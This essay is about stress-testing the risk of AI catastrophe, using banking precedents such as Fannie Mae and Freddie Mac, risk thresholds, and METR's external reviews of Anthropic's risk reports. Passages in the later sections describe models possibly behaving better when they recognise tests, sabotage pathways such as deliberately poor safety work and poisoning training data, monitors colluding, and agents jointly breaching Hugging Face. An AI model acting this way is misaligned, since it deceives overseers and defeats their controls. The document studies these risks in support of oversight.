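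Guy Carpenter's *Assessing the Current Landscape in AI Risk Quantification* (2026) accepts that AI "may create new single points of failure", but maintains that interrupting most current business uses would not necessarily produce a major accumulation of claims. This view deserves some weight because Guy Carpenter earns money by arranging reinsurance, so it has little reason to play down correlated losses. However, the view also depends on how companies use AI, which can change quickly.

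By September 2026 the firm had become Marsh Re, and its emphasis had shifted. Cordonnier and Davis (2026) write in *Cyber risk in the age of AI* that AI-enabled discovery of software flaws makes fast-moving attacks on widely used software and shared services more likely. They worry more about correlation than about severity alone, and advise insurers to search their portfolios for single points of failure. This advice suits a company that sells reinsurance and related analysis, but it is compatible with the earlier view, because the shared weakness may be an operating system or cloud provider that AI helps criminals attack, even if few businesses would suffer much from losing their AI model.

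Insurers also measure accumulation in claims, so a developer worried about deaths needs a different test. If a model gave the same wrong dosage to patients in hundreds of hospitals, many could die even though the hospitals might lose little revenue that week. The developer can ask its largest customers which decisions they leave to the model, how long they could work without it, and whether their fallback runs on the same model under another company's name.

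## Running the stress test and acting on the result

The arithmetic of a stress test is simple, but the order of the steps matters. Before anyone calculates a result, the developer sets the baseline and the risk threshold and decides how it will respond to a failure. The tester then changes one assumption at a time, changes several together, and finally works backwards from the threshold.

### Settling the rules in advance

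Suppose a developer plans to sell general access to a model that can write attack code. (The developer and its figures are invented.) In one of its scenarios, an attacker uses the model to shut down a region's hospitals for three days. The developer expects 20 serious attempts a year. A filter and a monitoring system would each miss 5% of them, and 2% of the attackers who got past both would complete the attack. The developer assumes that the two safeguards fail independently, so its baseline is

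20 × 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001,

or 0.1% a year. Strictly, this is the expected number of shutdowns per year, but for small values it is almost equal to the probability of at least one.

The developer sets a risk threshold of 0.5% a year for this scenario and writes down what it will do if the test fails. If changing one assumption takes the risk over the threshold, the developer will not release the model. If two assumptions have to change together, it will sell only to vetted customers. If all three have to change, it will release the model generally but repeat the test within three months. The developer needs these graded responses because a tester can make any product fail by choosing bad enough assumptions.

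A manager who sees a result of 0.6% a week before launch will be tempted to decide that 0.5% was too strict. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) lists protection against this kind of motivated reasoning among the main benefits of a threshold. It also warns that a threshold gives companies a reason to produce low estimates, so the developer has to set the baseline before the test too, using the figures in its assumption register. If it could cut its completion estimate from 2% to 0.5% after seeing the results, every pair of changes in the next table would pass.

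### From one change to three

The tester chooses an adverse value for each assumption. Attempts rise to 80 a year because someone has publicised a new jailbreak. A shared cause accounts for a fifth of each safeguard's failures. Under the beta-factor model, both safeguards then miss 0.2 × 0.05 + (0.8 × 0.05)², or 1.16%, of attempts, compared with 0.25% at the baseline. Completion rises to 6% because the AI model helps attackers more than the developer expected.

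| Assumptions changed | Annual probability | Result against 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | Pass |
| Attempts | 0.4% | Pass |
| Shared causes | 0.46% | Pass |
| Completion | 0.3% | Pass |
| Attempts and completion | 1.2% | Fail |
| Shared causes and completion | 1.4% | Fail |
| Attempts and shared causes | 1.9% | Fail |
| All three | 5.6% | Fail |

The baseline risk can rise fivefold before it reaches the limit. Each change alone multiplies the risk by between 3 and 4.6, so a tester who stopped after the single changes would report three passes, but any two changes together push the risk far past the limit.

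The pairs matter more because one event can cause both changes. For example, a new jailbreak that gets past the filter and the monitoring also attracts people who want to use it. For each pair, the tester should therefore ask whether one event could cause both changes.

The size of each change also needs a reason. With a shared-cause fraction of 0.22 instead of 0.2, the single-change test would have failed. The two language-model judges in Yang's experiment had an overlap of about 46%, and using that as the shared-cause fraction would put this developer's risk at 0.95% a year with nothing else changed. Unless the developer has tested its own filter and monitoring together, 0.2 is a mild assumption.

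### Working backwards from the threshold

In the reverse test, the tester starts at 0.5%, a fivefold rise in risk, and looks for the smallest errors that would produce it. If attempts, joint safeguard failure and completion all rise by the same factor, each has to rise by the cube root of five, or about 1.7. Attempts would go from 20 to 34, completion from 2% to 3.4%, and the share of attempts that get past both safeguards from 0.25% to 0.43%. A shared-cause fraction of only 0.04 would be enough to cause the rise in joint safeguard failure. None of the three errors would look alarming on its own, and the experts in SaferAI's cyber study often disagreed about the number of attackers by more than a factor of 1.7.

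Many other combinations also multiply the risk by five, so the tester needs a way to choose among them. The formal approach in finance is to pick the most plausible one. *Reverse Stress Testing Geopolitical Risk in Corporate Credit Portfolios* (Hurlin, Lajaunie and Pull, 2026) defines a reverse stress test as a search for the most probable scenario that takes a bank's capital below a set limit. The search needs a reference distribution, which gives the probability of each combination of shocks to growth, interest rates and other conditions. The computer discards every combination that leaves the bank's capital above the limit and picks the most likely of the rest.

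The same calculation is easy for the invented developer once somebody supplies a distribution. Suppose the tester is about two-thirds confident that the true number of attempts is within a factor of two of the estimate, and equally confident about completion. For joint safeguard failure, the tester is that confident only of being within a factor of four. If the logarithms of the three errors follow independent bell curves with standard deviations σ₁, σ₂ and σ₃, the likeliest route to the threshold gives each factor a share of the rise, measured in logarithms, equal to

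σᵢ² / (σ₁² + σ₂² + σ₃²).

Joint failure accounts for two-thirds of the rise. It increases by a factor of 2.9, while attempts and completion each increase by a factor of only 1.3. The developer should therefore spend its next month testing the safeguards together. Under the same assumptions, there is about a 17% chance that the true risk is already over the threshold, even though the central estimate is a fifth of the threshold.

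The tester made up the distribution. Banks can start from decades of records of unemployment, house prices and interest rates. *Generating Plausible Stress Scenarios via Large Deviations* (Deo, 2026) shows how to extend such records to losses more extreme than any in the data, but the method still needs observations and a model of how the factors behave together at their extremes. Deo adds that a model can match each factor's history and the correlations between factors, yet still produce extreme losses through the wrong combinations of factors. Nobody has years of records covering attempts, joint safeguard failures and completed attacks, so an AI tester cannot estimate the widths or check that the errors are independent.

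Supervisors have nevertheless run reverse tests without ranking every scenario by probability. In 2026 the European Central Bank told 110 banks to describe a geopolitical crisis that would cut their core capital ratio (roughly, shareholders' money as a share of risk-weighted assets) by three percentage points. That target was slightly harsher than the median fall in past crises, which was 2.25 to 2.5 points, according to the ECB's *Geopolitical risk reverse stress test of euro area banks* (2026). Each bank wrote the scenario it considered most relevant and material to itself, which did not have to be the most likely one.

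Some banks needed much larger shocks than others to reach the target. The ECB explained that a bank needing an implausibly large shock may have little risk, or its model may not respond properly to worse conditions. A developer can use the same check. If attempts have to rise a thousandfold before its risk model shows a problem, the tester should look for a route to harm that the risk model omits, such as a stolen copy of the AI model running without safeguards.

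AI testers can substitute ranges and written judgements for the missing distribution. Here the ranges are those that the invented developer's specialists consider believable.

| Assumption | Baseline | Fails alone at | Fails with equal rises in all three at | Believable range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 20 | 100 | 34 | 10 to 80 |
| Shared-cause fraction | 0 | 0.22 | 0.04 | 0 to 0.5 |
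| Completion | 2% | 10% | 3.4% | 1% to 6% |

Nobody has tested the safeguards together, so the range for shared causes includes values at which the test fails with no other change. The tester could write, "We consider 34 attempts a year quite possible, and we have no evidence that the shared-cause fraction is below 0.22." An outsider can dispute that sentence or collect the evidence. Hurlin and colleagues also recommend keeping a set of scenarios that are nearly as likely as the best one, even if they involve quite different events. A tester without a probability distribution can use judgement to record several believable routes to the threshold, so that the developer doesn't prepare for only one.

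### Changing the release

Under its own rules, the developer cannot offer general access, because two changes are enough to fail the test and one may be enough. It has to lower the risk, since it cannot fix this by raising capital as a bank would.

The developer could vet customers, which might cut expected attempts from 20 to 5 and the adverse figure from 80 to 20. With the other two assumptions still at their adverse values, the risk would be 1.4%. The developer could also replace the monitoring with a system that works differently from the filter. If tests then supported an adverse shared-cause fraction of 0.02, the risk would be 1.6% with attempts at 80 and completion at 6%. Neither measure is enough alone, but together they would reduce the risk to 0.41% with all three assumptions at their adverse values, which passes the test.

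Nagaraj and Lee argue that only prevention, not better detection, works against irreversible harm. Their proof assumes that a reviewer can never intercept the irreversible action in time. This assumption is too strong for an attack that takes weeks to prepare, but reasonable for one that needs only a single answer from the model. The developer should therefore count faster detection as reducing risk only if it can show that detection would come before the harm.

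Emergency plans need the same scrutiny. The ECB did not let banks assume any new government support. It also found that many banks planned similar crisis measures, which would work less well if everyone took them at once. An AI developer that relies on an outside security firm to contain an attack should ask how many of its competitors would need the same firm at the same time.

### Where thresholds come from

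The developer chose 0.5% itself. Other industries have official limits, some of them based on accident records. American aviation rules limit any failure that would prevent safe flight and landing to once per billion flight hours. Murray and colleagues convert this to one such failure in about 114,000 years of continuous flight by a single aircraft.

Regulators had found that serious accidents happened about once in a million flight hours, and that faults in the aircraft's systems caused about a tenth of them, or one in ten million hours. They then assumed that about 100 different faults could bring an aircraft down and allowed each a hundredth of that rate.

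Koessler and colleagues report that British nuclear regulation treats a plant's risk of killing a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per year and broadly acceptable below one in a million per year. Between the two limits, operators must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. The invented developer's 0.5% is 50 times the upper limit, but the comparison is loose because 0.5% is the chance of an event that could kill many people, whereas the nuclear limits concern the risk to an individual.

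AI developers have no accident record from which to derive a limit on total risk, but they can copy aviation's practice of dividing a total limit into smaller ones. Suppose five developers each have ten independent scenarios, and each scenario is exactly at its threshold of 0.5% a year. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then about 22% a year. No developer can prevent this by setting its own limits carefully, since it doesn't control what the other four allow.

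This is a practical argument for having regulators set the thresholds. Koessler and colleagues also argue that regulators have more legitimacy to do so. Whoever sets a limit has to weigh harms against benefits, decide how much the cost of safeguards should count, and choose how cautious to be when the estimates are uncertain. Those choices affect people who have no say in a company's decisions. Koessler and colleagues still want companies to experiment with thresholds now, and regulators could learn from the results.

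The published commitments are weaker. At the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, but they could define these by a model's capabilities instead of by the probability of harm. Koessler and colleagues accept that capability thresholds are easier to apply. They suggest using a risk threshold to set them, by working out what level of capability would make the risk too high and what safeguards would keep it low enough. They would use risk estimates to inform release decisions, but not as the only basis, because the estimates are so unreliable.

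That advice seems to conflict with deciding on the response in advance. A developer can reconcile the two by treating the written response as the default and requiring any manager who departs from it to record the reasons before the release. A manager may have good reasons, such as a new safeguard that the test did not include.

### The Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac test

A detailed test with a legal threshold can still fail if nobody updates it. By 2008, the American companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac owned or guaranteed about $5.2 trillion of home loans. A 1992 law had created a regulator for the two companies and required it to use a stress test to set how much capital they must hold. The regulator spent almost a decade building the test, which took effect in 2002. That year, prominent economists wrote in a paper published by Fannie Mae that the companies' risk of insolvency was "effectively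 zero" if they held the capital the test required.

Based on the figures they reported, both companies passed the test in all 24 quarters it was in use. In September 2008 the government took control of them, and the rescue eventually cost the Treasury $187.5 billion. In *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, Frame, Gerardi and Willen (2015) rebuilt the part of the test that covered 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, about three-quarters of the companies' business, to find out what had gone wrong.

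The regulator had estimated its model of borrower defaults using loans made between 1979 and 1997, and never re-estimated it. In the early data, borrowers with a deposit of less than 10% were about four times as likely to default as those with at least 40%. By the end of 2008, they were 16 times as likely. During the crisis, actual defaults were four to five times what the model predicted. Frame and colleagues found that re-estimating the same model every quarter would have cut the forecasting errors after 2006 by about half.

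The adverse scenario was also too mild. House prices fell by 11% in the test and by 18% in reality. In the test, they rose slightly for the first ten quarters, when the risk of default on new loans is increasing. Frame and colleagues criticize this rise more than the 11% fall, because few people had expected a national fall of 18%, and guarding against every extreme can cost more than it saves.

Their reconstruction also shows why a tester should change assumptions together. Frame and colleagues looked for when the test would have required more capital than the legal minimum for loan guarantees. With the original model and scenario, this happened only in the third quarter of 2008, when the companies failed. Either re-estimating the model or using the actual fall in prices would have brought the date forward to the end of 2007. Using the actual fall with an updated model that included extra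 information about borrowers would have brought it forward to the third quarter of 2006. Nobody could have known the actual fall in advance, so the last result shows what a harsher scenario could have revealed and doesn't mean the regulator should have known it.

Before 2006, even the improved test would have missed the danger because, under its "no new business" assumption, it covered only the loans already on the books. More than half of the loans that defaulted in 2008 dated from 2006 and 2007. An AI developer makes a similar assumption if it tests a model with today's customers and tools, then adds a million users and lets the model control other software. The figure of 20 attempts in the invented example should therefore be a forecast for the whole period until the next test.

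### Bank stress tests since 2009

The first big American bank test after the crisis, in 2009, had a better outcome. The government tested the 19 largest banking groups and told ten of them to raise about $75 billion in total. Regulators could publish bad results because the Treasury had promised to provide the capital if investors would not. Frame and colleagues attribute much of the test's credibility to this promise.

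Later tests are harder to evaluate. Large American banks stayed solvent in the 2020 pandemic, but governments were also supporting borrowers on a huge scale. The failures are easier to interpret. The Belgian-French bank Dexia passed a European test of bank capital in July 2011 but needed rescuing that October, when it could no longer get short-term funding. Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023 after rising interest rates cut the value of its bonds. It was not yet subject to the Federal Reserve's test, whose main scenarios in the preceding years had assumed low or falling rates. Either test might still have missed the danger if it had used larger shocks of the same kind.

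Banks and regulators have also argued about how much of the test to publish in advance. Hintze (2026) describes a 2024 lawsuit that blamed the Federal Reserve's secret models for volatile results. The central bank then proposed to publish its models and scenarios for comment. According to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2025), the draft scenarios would appear by 15 October and the final ones by 15 February of the test year. *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the board approved the changes by six votes to one in September 2026. The board will also average each bank's results over two years.

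Bank lobby groups say that publication makes the test more accurate and helps banks plan. Outsiders do need to see a model to find mistakes in it. Michael Barr, the governor who voted against the changes, said they would weaken the test and therefore the banks. 鲍 also cites Christopher Appel, a former Federal Reserve official who considers the exercise increasingly hollow, in the Chinese news report *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*. Appel would rather have supervisors use the test flexibly to find weaknesses and challenge banks' assumptions.

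The Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac case partly supports the critics. The law required that anyone with the data be able to reproduce that test, so the regulator published every equation and parameter. Any change then meant another round of public comment and a political fight with two powerful companies. Frame and colleagues think this discouraged updates and left the companies free to take risks that the model did not capture. But the regulator was also short of money and authority, so the case doesn't prove that publication alone stops a regulator from updating a test. The Federal Reserve is in a stronger position, and its new rules provide for public comment every year.

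For AI, a reasonable compromise is to publish the threshold, the method and the results of past tests, but withhold the next set of adverse cases from the staff who build the safeguards. If they know the test will use a certain jailbreak, they can train the filter to block it while similar ones still get through.

### When to test again

The housing regulator ran its test every quarter, which did little good because its model of mortgage defaults stayed the same. A retest has to include new estimates of any assumptions that may have changed.

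The developer should retest before releasing any model with a materially better result on a dangerous task, and whenever new tools or prompting raise the score of a model already in use. These improvements can come quickly. The best score on the Cybench hacking puzzles more than quadrupled between 2024 and 2025, and OpenAI rated a model Critical 17 months after saying that none of its models were at that level. A developer that retested only once a year could miss most of a change like this.

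A near miss should also trigger a retest. Suppose the invented developer had released the model on its original figures, which gave an 80% chance that its safeguards were independent and a 20% chance that the shared-cause fraction was 0.2. In the first year, an attacker got past both safeguards but failed to complete the attack. The chance of at least one such near miss in a year is about 5% if the safeguards are independent and 21% if they share causes. By Bayes' theorem, the developer should now put the chance of shared causes at about 51%, which raises its average estimate of the risk from 0.17% to 0.29% a year. That is still under the threshold, but a rise in attempts to 80 would now be enough on its own to fail the test, so under its own rules the developer has to withdraw general access.

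Changes in how people use the model, such as a large new group of customers, can matter as much as changes in the model. Because some changes go unnoticed, the developer also needs a fixed date for the next test, based on how far the estimated risk is below the threshold. If attempts, joint safeguard failure and completion each double in a year, the risk rises eightfold and uses up a fivefold margin in about nine months. If the developer needs three months to vet its customers or replace a safeguard, it needs the new result by month six. If only attempts double each year, the margin lasts more than two years. Given the recent pace of progress, a developer that doesn't know which case applies should plan for the shorter time.

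### Signs of an empty test

A long run of passes may mean the developer is careful or that the test cannot produce a fail. The tester can tell which by running the test on a release that ought to fail. With the filter switched off, the invented developer's risk is 20 × 0.05 × 0.02, or 2% a year. If the developer's model still gives a pass, something is wrong with the model. Every report should include the point at which the result changes, so readers can tell a narrow pass from a comfortable one.

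Mild shocks are harder to recognise because they can sound severe. A tester can compare each shock with the largest change in the same quantity over the past two years. If reported jailbreak attempts have already tripled in that time, a scenario in which they double is milder than recent history. The tester should also check whether conditions worsen from the start of the scenario. The housing regulator's scenario instead opened with more than two years of rising prices.

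Whether anyone uses the result is the easiest sign to check. In February 2026, the Federal Reserve (2026) voted to leave banks' stress-related capital requirements unchanged until 2027, so the 2026 test could not alter them. It wanted to wait for models that took account of public comments, and supervisors could still learn from the projected losses. An AI developer should be able to name a release that it delayed, restricted or changed because of a stress test. If it cannot, the tester should compare the date of the last result with the date managers approved the launch.

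## Having outsiders check the assumptions

A developer that runs its own stress test chooses the baseline, the adverse cases and the people who judge the result. Banks have the same problem with the models they use to value loans and set capital. American regulators expect banks to deal with it through "effective challenge", in which objective experts criticise a model and can get it changed.

### Competence, incentive and influence

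From 2011 until April 2026, the regulators' guidance held that effective challenge depended on "incentives, competence, and influence". Its replacement, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, calls for expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing to get changes made. According to the law firm Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), the old version covered reviewers' pay and reporting lines in detail. The new one says that a review's quality depends on its rigour "rather than on organizational structure".

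The guidance does not bind banks, and it excludes generative and agentic AI. Its definition of a model also leaves out simple arithmetic, so it would not cover the invented developer's multiplication of four numbers. The three conditions are still a good test of an AI auditor. Separation probably matters more for AI developers than for banks, because a bank's supervisors may notice if its reviewers are too lenient.

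Auditing assumptions about catastrophe takes two kinds of expertise that few people combine. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) asks for expertise in assessing frontier models and in how evaluations go wrong, for instance when a model only pretends to share its trainers' aims. Someone with those skills can dispute a capability score. Disputing a mean loss of $100 million also takes people who know what a hospital shutdown costs and how a heavy tail changes an average. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) shows how missing subject knowledge can limit an audit. Anthropic had used the automation of AI research as an early proxy for automation in other dangerous fields. METR thought this was probably right but did not investigate it deeply, because it lacked expertise in areas such as biological weapons and cybersecurity.

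An auditor's incentives depend largely on who pays it and what else it sells. Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Its first embedded evaluator (an outsider who works inside the company) was the consultancy Accenture. *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, published by Tom's Guide, reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for this work and that the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Non-profits that use their own funding avoid this conflict, but they still need the developer's permission to return.

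A lenient auditor is also unlikely to be proved wrong. If the true risk of a catastrophe is 1% a year, an auditor who calls it negligible has about a 90% chance of going ten years without one. Fear of a damaged reputation, which helps keep accountants honest, is therefore a weak incentive for these auditors. A developer can strengthen it by asking them to predict more frequent events, such as the number of near misses in the next six months.

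An outside review's influence depends partly on its timing. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) could not have delayed the launch of the model it discussed, Claude Opus 4.6, which had already been publicly available for weeks. According to the banking guidance, if a bank urgently needs a model before anyone has validated it, sound practice is to limit the model's use and watch it more closely. A developer with a fixed launch date could likewise sell only to vetted customers until the auditor has finished.

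Someone with power over the release also has to want the audit. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest in running the company, may request an outside review of its risk reports. The blogger thezvi (2026) noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust had not requested one when the August 2026 report came out.

### What an auditor can test at each level of access

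| Access | What the auditor can test | What the auditor still cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| Public documents | Whether the developer states any assumptions about severity, frequency and dependence, and whether its documents agree | What estimates lie behind words such as "low" |
| The risk model and its inputs | The arithmetic, the inputs that could reverse the decision, and the result with other ranges | Whether the inputs match what happens inside the company |
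| Internal incident records | How often safeguards fail, how often near misses occur, and whether failures coincide | How many failures nobody noticed |
| Staff and systems | Whether safeguards work as described, how often they fail together, and what staff know but have not written down | How often an unprecedented catastrophe would occur |

Outsiders can learn more by comparing a developer's public documents than by reading one alone. Anthropic's sabotage report said that none of 16 staff surveyed believed Opus 4.6 could soon replace an entry-level researcher, given better tools. Its system card for the same model recorded that three had first called this likely and two had thought it already possible. METR pointed out that the five changed their answers only after Anthropic followed up with them.

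An auditor with the risk model can rerun it with different ranges. In the invented hospital scenario, the developer's central estimate was 0.1% a year against a threshold of 0.5%, and the tester's ranges implied a 17% chance that the true risk was over the threshold. Suppose the auditor asks its own specialists for ranges before they see the developer's. They are no more certain than the tester, but they expect 40 attempts a year instead of 20, and they think 0.5% of attempts would get past both safeguards instead of 0.25%. The central estimate rises to 0.4%, still under the threshold, but the chance that the true risk is over it rises to about 45%. The auditor then changes the developer's inputs one at a time. Either change alone raises the chance to about 29%, so both disagreements deserve investigation.

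Incident records can show that a safeguard was not running. Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that a gap in one of its classifiers (filters that look for dangerous content) had gone unnoticed for eleven months, according to a security blogger's reading, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Red-teaming a filter in a laboratory would not reveal such a gap. Suppose a filter misses 5% of attacks when it is running, but a configuration error leaves a tenth of the traffic unfiltered. The true miss rate is then 14.5%, nearly three times the figure in the register. An auditor should therefore ask for logs showing how much traffic each safeguard covered, as well as incident reports.

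An auditor with access to staff and systems can send harmless imitation attacks through the live safeguards and count how many get past all of them, which measures the joint failure rate directly. METR recommended something similar when it advised Anthropic to red-team its review processes, including its monitoring of Claude Code, a programming tool. It also advised raising the coverage of that monitoring from 10% to nearly 100%. At 10% coverage, a monitor that catches 90% of the bad behaviour in the sessions it checks catches only 9% overall.

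Even with deep access, an auditor who works only from the developer's risk model may miss a route to catastrophe that the model omits. The auditor can reduce this danger by hiring a second team to write scenarios without seeing the developer's list. People who wrote neither list then compare the two and estimate the risk from any scenario the developer left out. The second team should define catastrophe for itself, since the developer's definition may be too narrow.

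In its first two reviews of Anthropic's sabotage reports, METR assessed the pathways Anthropic had listed and did not make its own list. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covers nine pathways, including leaks that sabotage the developer. The list for Opus 4.6 has eight and omits leaks. Anthropic may have had a good reason to drop them, but if METR had made a separate list, somebody would have had to explain the omission.

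### METR's reviews of Anthropic

For the 2025 pilot, METR read the unredacted report and a draft of Anthropic's internal review, interviewed employees, and asked whether anyone had blown the whistle about the report. It also gave Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of assumptions that METR's assessment would depend on. This is close to what an auditor of an assumption register would do, although METR could not publish the answers. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low. Anthropic revised its report during the review, and the number of problems METR listed fell from 23 to 12.

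METR objected more strongly to the Opus 4.6 report. It said the model might have behaved better in Anthropic's alignment tests because it recognised them as artificial, and that Anthropic had little evidence of what the model could not do. METR was unsure whether Opus 4.6 was incapable of hiding misaligned goals. It still agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but said its confidence depended partly on the model having been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

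That record is almost worthless as evidence about the rate of catastrophes. By the rule of three, four weeks without a catastrophe is consistent with a rate of up to 39 a year. The record is better evidence about the model's abilities, because many users would have had a chance to notice a dramatic new ability.

METR examined dependence in this review but did not measure it. It objected that three of the eight pathways relied on the same alignment assessment. Those pathways were deliberately poor work on safety research, poisoning the training data of later models, and sabotaging government decisions. METR also recommended using several different language models to check training environments, in case a single model missed something important or colluded. It warned that a message that triggers misbehaviour in one copy of Claude might also work on the monitors.

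However, METR accepted Anthropic's claim that low risk on every pathway means low risk overall. This is true only if each pathway's estimate already allows for the chance that the shared alignment assessment is wrong. As an invented example, suppose each of the eight pathways has a 0.01% chance per year of leading to a catastrophe, for a total of 0.08%. If there is a 10% chance that the alignment assessment is wrong, and the three pathways that rely on it would then each have a 1% chance, the total rises to about 0.38%, almost five times as much. A reviewer who approves the pathways one by one can miss this increase.

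Anthropic had argued that misalignment spreading between copies of the model would probably become noticeable before it caused a catastrophe. METR asked Anthropic to separate the claim that somebody would catch a large spread from the claim that an undetected large spread would not be catastrophic. The first is about how reliable the safeguards are and the second is about severity, so they need different evidence. METR did not estimate either, and its review contains no figures for deaths or financial losses.

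METR came closer to testing an estimate when it reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 report on automated research. Anthropic had rested its case mainly on the same survey of 16 employees. The lowest answer they could give was that the model had less than a 50% chance of becoming a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. If all 16 had thought the chance was 40%, they would all have chosen that answer, and Anthropic could have reported that nobody believed the model met the threshold. METR also found that the survey's title and wording might have encouraged low answers, and that one of the five people Anthropic followed up with never directly answered the question.

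METR recommended a larger sample, neutral wording, and either an option below 1% or a free choice of percentage. It found the report's evidence inadequate but agreed that the risk was very low because of evidence from elsewhere, including its own tests of the model. This is a good example of effective challenge, because a reviewer who asked only whether the conclusion was right would have left a poor survey in place for the next model, when the answer might matter more.

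By August 2026 the question had become harder. Anthropic plans stronger security and monitoring for when its AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one, as Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. Anthropic said its models had not reached that point. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal test scores and training data and interviewing staff. It estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

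In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR used its own data and ranges to test Anthropic's assumption about the speed of capability growth. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold, which Anthropic had said they had not. METR's Ajeya Cotra went further and wrote that the threshold appeared to have been crossed, in a comment quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The review appeared almost four months after the date it assessed, which is a long delay when progress is accelerating.

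Readers cannot fully check METR's reasoning. Its best guess was that about 80% of the speed-up came from Anthropic's use of its own AI, but Rodriguez reports that Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind this figure, including much of the evidence METR found most convincing. METR could at least disclose that redactions had affected its findings. An auditor in this position could also publish its ranges for each input, so that outsiders can see what the conclusion depends on even without seeing the evidence.

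The depth of access varies greatly, even between reviews by the same organisation. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) draws only on Anthropic's internal report and describes itself as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto its publication, as it could with METR's two reviews from earlier in the year, but made no redactions to this one. A veto can distort the public record even if the developer rarely uses it, because readers never learn about a review that did not appear.

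### Reviews beyond one company

In a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk that AI agents used inside the companies could start running without authorisation. An evaluator with access to several developers could compare their registers to find shared suppliers and weaknesses, which no developer can do alone.

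METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, also documented the breach of Hugging Face in July 2026. METR's counts of the agents that communicated and joined in are evidence about dependence, but they come from one incident. To test the developer's assumptions, somebody would also have to find out how often agents would act together in other settings, and how much damage they could have done to a target such as a hospital network. METR's proposed method for investigating incidents, as Tom's Guide describes it, includes reading transcripts, interviewing employees and studying the training conditions that may have encouraged the behaviour. Those steps could help answer the first question, but answering the second requires people who understand the target.

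Nagaraj and Lee give an economic reason for having someone examine companies together. In their model of cyberattacks, firms that can infect one another spend too little on prevention, and the shortfall grows with the damage each could spread to the others. An auditor who asks only whether a developer has protected itself would miss this shortfall.

### What laws and pledges require

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes furthest on severity. Companies that sign it agree to build and model scenarios for each systemic risk and to estimate the probability and severity of the harm. The estimates can be numbers or words such as "unlikely" and "high". Companies also agree to judge the overall risk as well as each separate one, which requires some assumption about how the risks depend on each other, but the code gives no method for combining them. It also requires independent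 outside evaluations, except for models similar to ones already shown to be safe and for companies that look for a qualified evaluator but can't find one. These evaluators test the model, but the code does not require them to re-estimate the probability or severity of the harm.

California's SB 53 relies on disclosure. A large developer must publish how it assesses catastrophic risk and how it uses third parties to do so, and must summarise its assessments when it releases a new frontier model. The law's definition of catastrophic risk sets a level of severity, but a developer can comply without giving a probability. It can also comply without an outside audit, as long as it discloses how far third parties were involved. No outsider has to check whether the developer was right to treat linked events as separate incidents. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, largely follows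 the Californian approach and adds a 72-hour deadline for reporting serious safety incidents. Such reports could eventually help auditors estimate how often near misses happen.

In September 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement. According to Anthropic, the companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. A company could keep this pledge by having an auditor confirm that it followed its own procedures, even if those procedures relied on a severity estimate that nobody had questioned.

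Anthropic has acted on its own pledge by giving six METR employees company hardware, office space and access similar to that of its own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. They can publish without approval, subject to limited redactions of information such as customer data and model architecture. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes this as the highest of three levels. Evaluators on the middle level see less but can also publish without approval, while those on the lowest, including SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need permission to publish. OpenAI has promised a similar arrangement.

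METR's new access could let it examine every row of an assumption register, but METR would have to choose to do so, because the pledge only provides access and doesn't specify a test of severity or dependence. Staff time is also limited. Anthropic compares the arrangement to regulators' permanent examiners in large banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs replies, in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, that banks get whole teams of examiners with decades of practice, and that six people will struggle just to read what a frontier developer produces. This is a reason for the six to start with the assumptions that could reverse a release decision. They could test three or four of those properly and say publicly which they left untested.

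### Insurers as testers

An insurer that covers an AI developer loses money if it underestimates the risk, so unlike most auditors, it has a financial incentive to estimate the risk accurately. It can also influence the developer by raising the premium or refusing cover. But an insurer only has reason to test the risks it knows it covers.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* suggests that many insurers cover AI agents without knowing it. The study found that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents may sit in ordinary policies that were not designed for them, as Rosanes reports in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*. Most of this exposure is in cyber, directors' liability, general liability and technology errors policies that neither include nor exclude AI, and it is largely unpriced. Some insurers have responded by explicitly including AI in their policies. Others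 have excluded it, which leaves them with little more reason to study the danger than insurers that cover it by accident.

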